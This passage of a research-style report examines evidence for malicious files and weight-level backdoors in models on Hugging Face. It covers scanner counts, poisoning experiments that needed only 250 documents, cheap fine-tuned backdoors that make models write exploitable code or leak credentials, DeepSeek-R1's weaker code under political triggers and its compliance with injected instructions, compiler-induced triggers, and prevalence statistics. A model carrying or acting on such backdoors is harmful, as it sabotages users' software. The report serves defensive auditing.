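| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | A risky way of combining NumPy and PyTorch (42%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | A marker for a 3D graphics file format (83%) |

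Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for poor programming, which may be a security problem without being an attack. Of the four tools, only YARA searches for known malware patterns, but most of its matches were file-format markers or signs that a program checks for a virtual machine. Siddiq and colleagues don't consider these clear evidence of malware. They also ran file scanners, including ClamAV and ModelScan, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading.

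This is mildly reassuring about custom code on Hugging Face, but the scanners mostly detect patterns that someone has already written a rule for. The study also did not try to count malicious pickle files, so it doesn't update JFrog's or MalHug's figures.

### Suspected architectural backdoors

Guardian also scans for architectural backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow models. Childress and colleagues cite a public file called SoccerTwos.onnx, which Guardian labels "Suspicious" because it supposedly contains one. They call these findings suspicious rather than confirmed, since no public analysis had yet shown that the dormant branches in such models can be triggered. That seems right, because a legitimate model may also have branches that run only under certain conditions.

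An analyst might settle the SoccerTwos case by tracing the conditions that activate the branch. If no input can activate it, or if it has an ordinary purpose, the label is a false alarm.

It is unclear how many such cases there are on Hugging Face. Protect AI says that it "identified additional architectural backdoors" but gives no count. The introduction to Childress and colleagues' survey reads as if all 352,000 issues were suspicious branches, although a later passage correctly describes them as unsafe or suspicious findings in general. The survey also lists structural backdoors from a 2024 TrojAI round as real-world incidents, but these came from a set of test models.

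Nguyen and colleagues found no architectural backdoors among the 289 flagged models whose use they examined most closely. Of these, 237 had a problem with code that runs when the model is loaded, 59 had a problem with unsafe operations during use, and a few had both. These models appeared in certain Python programs and were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show how common architectural backdoors are on the hub.

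### How often developers use flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues also searched public code on GitHub for the names of all 16,977 flagged models. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. The model mentioned most often was a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for software tests.

A sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads came next, appearing in 449 repositories. It is flagged because its pickle file could run code. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which had switched to safetensors. The flag alone doesn't establish that this or any other model is malicious, although the study refers at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts". The flagged models also include YOLO11, a widely reused image model from Ultralytics.

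The researchers then studied how programs use these models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the program and which conditions control it. An algorithm found 809 recurring patterns around the marker in these graphs, which the researchers reduced to 195 by removing patterns contained in larger ones.

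None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. Some programs tested a condition before loading a model, but only to choose between models or see whether a copy was already on the computer. The study shows that such checks are uncommon in programs' code, but its method looks for common patterns and could miss the occasional project that verifies its models. A company might also check a model before its developers write any code.

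The researchers also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flag. The conditions for the reported problem were present in 553 of them. Most involved files that can run code when loaded. Of these, 272 used functions that lack a suitable safeguard, and 261 omitted or disabled an available one. Some of the omissions may matter less with newer software, because PyTorch's safer loading mode has been the default since version 2.6.

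Loading a harmless file this way does no damage, but if an attacker replaced one of these models with a malicious version, most of the programs would have little to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues present their figures as potential exposure, since a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs it. But they searched only for exact names in public code, so they will have missed some uses.

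### What each count measures

None of these counts estimates the prevalence of weight-level backdoors, because the scanners examine only code, file formats and model structure.

| Source and date | Count | What was searched | What a finding means | Check for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | 3,354 models | Over 400,000 models | The model can run arbitrary code | None reported |
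| JFrog, 2024 | About 100 models, 10 "truly malicious" | PyTorch and Keras models | Hidden code acts when the model loads | JFrog says it excluded false positives |
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 91 models and 9 dataset scripts | 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets | Malicious code, including some demonstrations | Manual review |
| JFrog, March 2025 | Over 96% false positives | Models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning | JFrog considers the warning wrong | JFrog's own analysis |
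| Protect AI, April 2025 | 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | 4.47 million model versions | An unsafe or suspicious feature, whatever its purpose | No rate published |
| Childress and colleagues, 2025 | One named example, no total | ONNX and TensorFlow models scanned by Guardian | A structure resembling an architectural backdoor | No public proof that it can be triggered |
| Siddiq and colleagues, 2026 | 2,562 repositories with YARA matches | 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code | Code matches a malware-detection rule | Most matches are file-format markers |
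| Nguyen and colleagues, January 2026 data | 16,977 models | Protect AI's database | The database lists a security problem | Relies on the database |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | 3,757 models in 5,040 repositories | Public code on GitHub | The code contains a flagged model's name | Does not show that anyone runs the code |

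## Whether backdoors have been found in the weights of models in use

File scanners don't examine what a model has learned, so they can't provide evidence of backdoors in the weights. Researchers have planted many such backdoors in their own copies of models, and others have noticed suspicious behaviour in models that companies released. Confirming a malicious backdoor would require finding hidden behaviour in the weights of a model that other people use, and evidence that somebody put it there to do harm. Semgrep wrote on 10 July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. Several apparent counterexamples each lack something that a confirmed case would need.

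### How few poisoned documents are enough

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can put text on the web, so an outsider could try to plant a backdoor without access to the model. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

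Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

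Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To check whether it did, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

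With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack still worked on it. Its 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

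The researchers then tried other behaviours and a later stage of training:

| Stage of training | Model | Behaviour after the trigger | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | Model size and amount of clean text | 250 documents worked at every size |
| Continued pretraining | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Switches from English to German | Share of poisoned text, 0.1% to 5% | Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples |
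| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | Clean examples, 1,000 to 100,000 | Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples |

Repeating the fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's online service gave the same result. The fine-tuned Llama models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested backdoors that made a model output gibberish or switch to German, which is harmless compared with stealing passwords. They chose these behaviours because they could measure them in a model that had only been through pretraining. Commercial models go through further training to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive it. When they kept training Pythia on clean text, the language switch slowly became less reliable.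 Semgrep cites this research as showing that a little poisoning in pretraining can produce "persistent behaviors", which overstates what the experiments showed. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour or for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. That is far more than the attack needs. However, a developer might well filter out pages of random tokens, although fluent text with a subtler purpose would be harder to catch.

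### What it costs to plant a backdoor

An attacker who fine-tunes a copy of a model and uploads it controls all the extra training data, so planting a backdoor is much easier. Digital Trends, relying on a report in The Register, describes an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. With ten poisoned examples, she got an open-weight model to reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. It took about an hour and cost under $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

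The ProjectDiscovery attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the model handed over a project's credentials, apparently cost even less: under $50, according to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. That figure comes from a personal blog, and Help Net Security gives no price, but the amount seems plausible compared with what Paxton-Fear spent.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes using the method to plant the same backdoor in five well-known open-weight models, with one small round of fine-tuning for each. The trigger was a concept, which the author found harder to train than a fixed phrase because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn the wrong one. Still, every model the author checked ended up behaving the same way.

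These experiments show that difficulty and expense are no longer reasons to assume weight-level backdoors are rare, but they don't show how common such backdoors are. Each researcher deliberately planted a backdoor and then checked that it worked, so the experiments measure how often an attempt succeeds. The number of backdoored models on a hub also depends on how many people make the attempt and upload the result, which experiments of this kind can't measure, however many are run.

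Easy attacks may also be rare if attackers have a better option. A malicious model file gives its author control of the victim's computer as soon as somebody loads it. A backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if the victim uses the model for the right task and the trigger appears. But a file scanner may catch the malicious file and can't detect the backdoor. An ordinary thief would probably choose the file, while a patient attacker with a particular target might prefer the backdoor.

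### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

The best-known suspicious behaviour in a released model comes from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests in which it asked the model to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the results.

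With "Tibet" as the trigger, the model almost fits the formal definition of a backdoored model. The behaviour depends on a condition, a user would not expect it, and it could do real damage. But the effect is modest. The share of programs with vulnerabilities rose by eight percentage points, a factor of about 1.4, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flags a coding model only if a phrase more than doubles that share. An attacker who wanted to sabotage Tibetan control systems would presumably have aimed for a larger increase.

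CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on political subjects, as Chinese rules require of AI services. A model trained to treat certain names as undesirable may do worse work whenever they come up. Other researchers had already found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Alternatively, the training data may contain little good code connected with Tibet, or some of the difference may be due to chance, since CrowdStrike tried many combinations of words and the most striking of many results tends to exaggerate the true effect.

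Further tests could separate some of these explanations. If the code also got worse for obscure regions with no political importance, a lack of training data would be the more likely cause. Political training would be more likely if the code got worse only for groups the Chinese government disapproves of. Neither result would show whether anyone at DeepSeek intended the model to write insecure code.

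The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in autumn 2025. It found that agents built on R1-0528, an updated version of R1, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. When prompted using a common method for bypassing safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government claims about four times as often as the US models.

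These results are good reasons to be careful with the models, but poor evidence of a backdoor. Weak safety training would explain the 94% and the factor of 12. The method for getting round that training was already public, so no secret phrase was needed. The political answers depend on the subject, as a backdoor depends on its trigger, but anybody who asks about the subject can see them, and Chinese law gives the developer an obvious reason to produce them. A company that hires an auditor to look for backdoors may well reject such a model anyway, but the auditor should then report the reason as weak security or political bias.

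### Triggers that nobody planted

The largest count of suspicious models comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. They reconstructed what they call natural triggers in 31 of the 100 most-downloaded models in their sample from Hugging Face. They don't claim that almost a third of popular models have backdoors, and given their method, that conclusion would be wrong.

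A compiler for AI models converts a model into a form that runs faster on particular hardware, and changes the order of some calculations in the process. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In the researchers' preliminary tests, compiling changed a model's scores by less than about one part in a million and never changed its answer on a hundred randomly chosen images.

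Such tiny changes matter only when the model is almost undecided. An image classifier gives every possible label a score and chooses the highest. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for an image *x* that minimises the squared gap between the two leading scores:

$$\min_x \left(M_{1}(x) - M_{2}(x)\right)^2$$

Here *M*₁(*x*) is the uncompiled model's highest score for the image and *M*₂(*x*) is its second highest. Suppose the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2.3000001 and 2.3000000. If compiling lowers the first by 0.0000002 and doesn't change the second, the answer changes from cat to dog.

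For each model, the researchers started with 100 ordinary photographs and adjusted them until the two scores were nearly equal. They kept an image if the compiled model gave a different answer from the original. They then replaced the least important pixels with random values, a few at a time, as long as the answer still changed in at least 80% of the random versions. They called the remaining pixels the trigger. This worked for 31 of the 100 models, including one from Microsoft with more than 220 million downloads.

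The compiler was the official version, and the researchers had not altered the models. Nothing in the results suggests that Microsoft or any other publisher had tampered with them. Any trained classifier has some images on which two labels almost tie, and a search that follows the model's gradients is very good at finding them. The same search found triggers in small image models that the researchers used for their experiments, even after further fine-tuning. For three such models, it found 88, 98 and 126 triggers from 1,000 starting images.

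The triggers would also be awkward for an attacker to use. In one of the published examples, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels. If the image had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker would have to control the remaining half or so to move the answer between two labels to which the model already assigned equal probability.

Chen and colleagues also built a deliberate version of the attack. They split a model in two at an activation layer, which can set numbers below a cut-off to zero. They designed a small patch for the corner of the image and chose the cut-off so that one internal number fell just below it in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. They then trained the second part of the model to give the attacker's answer whenever that number exceeded the cut-off. The patch had no effect before compiling, but afterwards it produced the attacker's answer on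 about 97% to 100% of images across six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware.

An auditor would have struggled to catch this backdoor, because four established detectors scored the uncompiled model about the same as a clean one. An organisation that compiles a model before using it should therefore test the compiled version. Further fine-tuning helped only partly, cutting the attack's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24% in three of the models.

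The planted trigger is small, works on nearly any image and produces an answer that the attacker picked, whereas the natural triggers are large and fragile, and produce whatever answer the near-tie happens to give. An investigator would look for this kind of difference, because finding a trigger proves very little by itself. A model accepts so many possible inputs that a determined search will usually find some with odd effects. Researchers should therefore run the same search on models they know to be clean. If it finds triggers there about as often, finding one in a suspect model is hardly evidence of an attack. The teams in the TrojAI programme had the same problem with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted.

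### The search for a confirmed case

Semgrep's statement is about public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used models. Semgrep doesn't say how it checked, so the statement is best read as the opinion of a well-informed company. The obvious test is to examine the cases people cite as real attacks.

A fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, is the clearest recent example of a malicious upload. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the attacker copied the real model's description almost word for word and told users to run a script to start it. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attacker may have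 inflated that number. The security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, some named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

This attack was covert and plainly criminal, and it may have reached many people. But the malware came from a script supplied alongside the model, and The Hacker News reports no change to the weights. A user who loaded only the weights into trusted software would have avoided it.

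Security companies sometimes blur this distinction. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes backdoored models as ones that behave normally until a trigger appears, and says it will give real-world examples. To show that the risk is "tangible", it cites JFrog's count of 400 models with malicious code, out of more than a million on Hugging Face. That count is of malicious files, so it can't contradict Semgrep's statement about poisoning.

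Other backdoors were in the weights, but the researchers who put them there disclosed them. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a coding model that its author trained over a weekend in early 2025 to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. The author published the method and, for a time, let visitors try the model online. BadSeek does count as a backdoored model on the internet, but nobody was deceived into using it.

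PoisonGPT is harder to classify. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise answered normally. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI, and then publicly disclosed what it had done. A user who missed the misspelling could have mistaken the model for the original. But the company wanted to warn people about the risk, and the false answer was of little use to an attacker.

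| Case | Hidden behaviour in the weights? | Did the publisher disclose it? | Evidence of intent to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes | Yes, after the upload | No, a demonstration |
| BadSeek, 2025 | Yes | Yes, from the start | No, a demonstration |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | A conditional weakness | No | No |
| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | None reported | No | Yes |

A confirmed malicious backdoor would have the answers "yes", "no" and "yes" in one row. None of these cases does, so they don't contradict Semgrep's statement. That statement doesn't cover obscure models, which include most of the fine-tuned copies that pseudonymous users upload to hubs.

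The lack of a confirmed case is somewhat reassuring for the most popular models, but much less so for others. Thousands of researchers use and probe the popular models, so someone would probably have found a crude backdoor with an easily guessed trigger. Few users of other models test the weights at all, and the available tests work best on backdoors that have a fixed trigger phrase and a conspicuous result.

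Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they contain only what somebody has noticed and reported. Suppose a backdoored model adds a vulnerability to a company's software and a thief uses it a year later. The investigators will find the vulnerability and may trace it to code an AI model wrote. They will probably stop there, since ordinary models write insecure code too, and the database will record a data breach or a coding error. Malware in a script produces much better evidence, because analysts can read the code and see where it sends the stolen files.

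### How anyone could prove intent

The malware's behavior is enough to conclude that whoever made the fake Privacy Filter meant harm. It set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it, checked for signs that an analyst was watching and sent passwords to an outside server, none of which a legitimate model needs to do. A backdoor in the weights could in principle be equally strong evidence of intent. If a certain phrase made a model write code that contacted an unknown server, and the server turned out to collect stolen data, hardly anyone would think it was an accident.

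Most backdoors that a careful attacker would choose are harder to confirm, because insecure code, a biased ranking or a missed safety warning can also come from ordinary mistakes. An investigator would need several kinds of evidence to argue that the behavior was planted.

A precise trigger is one sign that a backdoor was planted. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with language switching and harmful requests, phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. An accidental association usually spreads more widely, as it apparently did in DeepSeek-R1, where several politically sensitive subjects affected the answers. A model that misbehaves after one meaningless string but not after similar ones has probably been trained to do so. An imprecise trigger doesn't show that the behavior is accidental, however, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that garbled triggers often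 work on planted backdoors, and AISLE deliberately planted one that responds to a concept.

Comparing the model with its parent can narrow down when the behaviour appeared. If the public parent ignores the string and the fine-tuned copy reacts to it, the fine-tuning is the likely source. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that a bad actor could present the changed weights as an improved or quantised version. If the uploader says that quantisation explains the difference, the investigator would have to quantise the parent in the same way and see whether the behaviour appears. If it doesn't, the uploader's account is false or at least incomplete.

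The strongest evidence would usually come from the developer's records. A dataset with hundreds of examples that pair the same odd phrase with stolen credentials is hard to explain innocently. Records of who added those examples, and when, could identify a person, and messages could show why they did it. An investigator could also retrain the model with and without the suspicious examples to confirm that they cause the behaviour. Retraining a large model would be very expensive, but retraining a fine-tuned copy might cost no more than Paxton-Fear's experiment did. Someone who downloads a model from a hub has none of these records and can't compel the developer to produce them. A court or regulator might be able to, if it can identify the developer and has jurisdiction.

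Even with good records, an investigator may be able to clear the developer but not identify who was responsible. If the poisoned text came from the public web, the developer may have collected it in good faith along with billions of other pages. The investigator would then have to find out who wrote 250 documents, perhaps years earlier and under false names. They would also have to find out whether the writers meant to plant a backdoor, because a repeated phrase on the web can also be a joke, an advertisement or a mistake in a template.

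Disclosure matters as well as intent. When a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking and documents this, nobody has to prove that the refusals are intentional, and users who dislike them can choose another model. If the developer hid a similar rule that affected only certain customers, those customers would have good reason to call it a backdoor, even though the training method might be the same.

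## Calculating what a scan result says about one model and about all models

Nobody has confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model, so auditors have no measured prevalence to use. They have only a scan result and the error rates that the scanner's developers measured. Bayes' rule shows what these imply about a single model, and a related formula shows what they imply about a whole hub. All the prevalences in these calculations are therefore invented for illustration.

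### How much a clean scan lowers the probability

The calculation starts with a prior, the probability that the model has a backdoor before anyone scans it. If *π* is the prior, *s* the scanner's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate, the probability after a clean scan is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With a prior of 1%, 100 of 10,000 models like this one have a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 36 out of 41, or 0.878, on models with a fixed malicious response. At that sensitivity, the scanner would miss about 12 of the 100. If it never flags a clean model, it would also pass all 9,900 clean ones, so the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan would be 12 in 9,912, or 0.12%. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the scanner would miss 80 and the probability would fall only to 0.8%.

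| Prior | After a clean scan, sensitivity 0.878 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.008% |

The false positive rate hardly affects these figures. Raising it from zero to 20% changes the 0.12% to 0.15%.

With only 41 test models, the measured sensitivity is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 95%, which would put the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan between 0.26% and 0.05%. But this interval accounts only for chance variation among similar models. All 41 had the same trigger and the same malicious output, and the researchers had made 39 of them, so the interval doesn't apply to other kinds of backdoor.

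A scan is useless against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, because *s* is practically equal to *f*. The terms cancel, leaving the probability practically unchanged.

The prior is the auditor's own judgement. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) wrote *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* for vets and doctors with the same problem. They say that anyone who bases a prior on outside evidence must be able to justify it, because it can strongly affect the result. An auditor of a pseudonymous upload would struggle to justify one. The auditor can instead report the factor by which the scan changes the odds, (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.12 in the first example. For a client who thinks the odds of a backdoor are 1 to 99, this factor reduces them to about 1 to 810. A more suspicious client can start from other odds.

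Small probabilities add up for an organisation with many models. If a company uses 50 unrelated models, each with a 1% prior probability of having a backdoor, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is 39%. Clean scans of all 50 reduce that chance to 6% if the scanner's sensitivity is 0.878, but only to 33% if its sensitivity is 0.2.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models. In a million models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

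Vets regularly deal with this. Lewis and Torgerson describe a herd of 118 cattle in north-east England, where bovine tuberculosis is rare. One animal tested positive in a skin test, and they estimated that about 0.96% of the herd was infected. Government policy was then to give the other animals a blood test with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. At that infection rate, an animal that failed the blood test had only a 20% chance of being infected.

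The false positive rate of Microsoft's scanner could be much worse than 3.5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms among 13 clean models. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce 13 correct results in a row 5% of the time:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

With a prior of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.878, a flag from a scanner with no false positives proves that the model has a backdoor. If the false positive rate is 1%, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is 47%, and if the rate is 21%, the probability is 4%. The test on 13 models was too small to distinguish between these rates. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the auditor wants at least half of all flags to be correct, the scanner may wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 11,400. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would require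 scanning about 34,000 clean models without a false positive.

The auditor can also check each flag, as animal-health authorities routinely do with positive tests. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that these authorities' calculations usually assume no false positives, because vets investigate every positive animal until they have confirmed or ruled out the infection. If a scanner recovers a working trigger, the auditor can put it into fresh prompts and see whether the behaviour appears. That would remove flags caused by a chance similarity between answers, but it wouldn't show whether anyone planted the trigger. If the scanner reports only an unusual pattern in the weights, the auditor may have nothing to test.

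### Which models to count

A statement about "all models" must define which models it covers. Meletis and colleagues list four things that vets must settle before a survey: what counts as a case, which population they mean, which period, and the design prevalence (the level of infection that the survey should be able to rule out). For models, a case could be any hidden conditional behaviour or only one that somebody planted to do harm. The second definition is closer to what people worry about, but a scanner can't apply it.

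The simplest population is every upload on a hub. It is easy to sample, but it includes repositories that contain no model, and these made up almost a fifth of all repositories on Hugging Face in 2024. It also counts a popular model many times if people have uploaded many copies.

Counting distinct models avoids duplicates, but somebody has to decide when two files are the same model. A quantised copy has its parent's abilities but not necessarily its backdoor. When Tanveer rounded the weights of his backdoored models to four-bit precision and back, the planted output disappeared in every case he measured. He warns against treating this as a general cure, and an attacker could plan for quantisation. A survey that scans only the parent could therefore be wrong about the copy, and vice versa.

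A user may care most about the chance that a typical download is backdoored. For this, the survey has to weight each model by its downloads:

$$\pi_w = \frac{\sum_i d_i b_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Here *dᵢ* is the number of downloads of model *i*, and *bᵢ* is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if not. Suppose a hub has 1,000 models and a million total downloads. If ten models with 50 downloads each have backdoors, the prevalence is 1% of models but only 0.05% of downloads. If instead the only backdoored model has 100,000 downloads, the prevalence is 0.1% of models but 10% of downloads.

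Real usage is similarly uneven. Most of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied never appeared in the public code they searched, but the popular sentiment classifier was also running in 82 public applications on Hugging Face. An unweighted survey would count this classifier the same as a model nobody has ever loaded. Weighting by downloads is imperfect because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and an attacker can inflate the count.

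### From the share flagged to the share backdoored

A survey gives the share of models that the scanner flags, called the apparent rate *r*. It consists of the backdoored models that the scanner catches and the clean ones that it wrongly flags:

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

Here *π* is the prevalence in the chosen set. Rearranging gives *r* = *f* + *π*(*s* − *f*), and solving for *π* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

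$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.878 flags 12 of 1,000 randomly chosen models. The estimated prevalence of backdoored models is 1.4% if the scanner has no false positives, 0.8% if its false positive rate is 0.5%, and 0.23% if that rate is 1%. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, the estimate is −0.35%, which is impossible.

A negative estimate often means that the assumed error rates are wrong for the population, which is how Lewis and Torgerson interpret it, but in a small survey it can also arise by chance. A scanner with a false positive rate of 1% would flag ten of 1,000 clean models on average. If it flagged only eight, the estimate would be negative.

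If *s* equals *f*, the formula divides by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that a test provides no information about prevalence if it is equally likely to flag true cases and others. Tanveer may have found an example when he compared the weights of three modified Llama models with those of their parent. His rule flagged all three, but only two had backdoors, and the third had harmless fine-tuning. One harmless model isn't enough to measure a false positive rate, but if the rule flags every fine-tuned model, a survey of fine-tuned models would flag 100% of them whether or not any had a backdoor.

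Uncertainty about the error rates carries over into the estimate. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. They corrected this figure using an earlier study of the test's accuracy, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study, so testing more women in the main survey would have done little to reduce it.

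There are even fewer clean models, only 13, and none of them produced a false alarm. The standard formula for the error estimates the uncertainty in *f* from *f*(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* is zero, so it would wrongly treat the false positive rate as perfectly known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly, and that the other frequentist intervals it considers assume known error rates. Anyone who surveys a hub should therefore repeat the calculation over a range of plausible error rates.

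### A survey of 1,000 models with no flags

Now imagine that somebody picks 1,000 models at random from a hub with two million, runs Microsoft's scanner on all of them and gets no flags. The best estimate of the prevalence is zero, but the useful result is the upper bound. If the true apparent rate were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no flags about 5% of the time. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the highest prevalence compatible with the survey at 95% confidence:

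$$\pi_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

This assumes the scanner produces no false positives, which is the cautious choice. If it did produce them, a survey with no flags would be stronger evidence that backdoors are rare.

| Assumed sensitivity | Highest prevalence compatible with the survey | Backdoored models among two million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.878 | 0.34% | 6,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 12,000 |
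| 0.2 | 1.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 30% | 600,000 |

At a sensitivity below about 0.3%, we couldn't rule out from the survey that every model on the hub has a backdoor. That possibility is absurd, but a clean survey is weak evidence that few models are backdoored if the scanner can't find the kinds of backdoors attackers plant.

Vets use the same formula to plan surveys. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* calculates how many herds a country must test to show that it is free of this cattle disease. With a sensitivity of 80%, a design prevalence of 3.5% of herds and 95% confidence, the answer is 106 herds, which matches the formula above. To rule out a backdoor prevalence of one in 10,000 at the same confidence, a survey would need about 34,000 models at a sensitivity of 0.878, or 300,000 at 0.1.

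If a survey of the 1,000 models produced no flags, the scanner's false positive rate on models from this hub could be no higher than about 0.3%, compared with the 21% that the 13 clean models allow. This limit holds for almost any sensitivity, since it only requires the scanner to flag backdoored models at least as often as clean ones. Nobody would have to know in advance which of the 1,000 models were clean.

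### Why sensitivity is the missing number

Lewis and Torgerson point out that a test that is accurate in the laboratory, on samples whose status is usually known, may be less accurate on individuals from the population of interest. They advise considerable caution with accuracy figures from a test's manufacturer. The test in the lumpy skin disease report had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia.

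Every published sensitivity for a backdoor scanner comes from backdoors that researchers made. The vets could go to Bulgaria and test naturally infected cattle, but nobody has a collection of models that real attackers have backdoored.

The gap between laboratory and field is probably wider for models than for cattle, because a virus doesn't choose its form to defeat a particular test. The overall sensitivity of a scanner is an average over the kinds of backdoor that attackers use:

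$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here *wₖ* is the share of real backdoors that are of kind *k*, and *sₖ* is the scan's sensitivity to that kind. Researchers can measure *sₖ* by planting backdoors of kind *k*, but *wₖ* depends on what attackers do.

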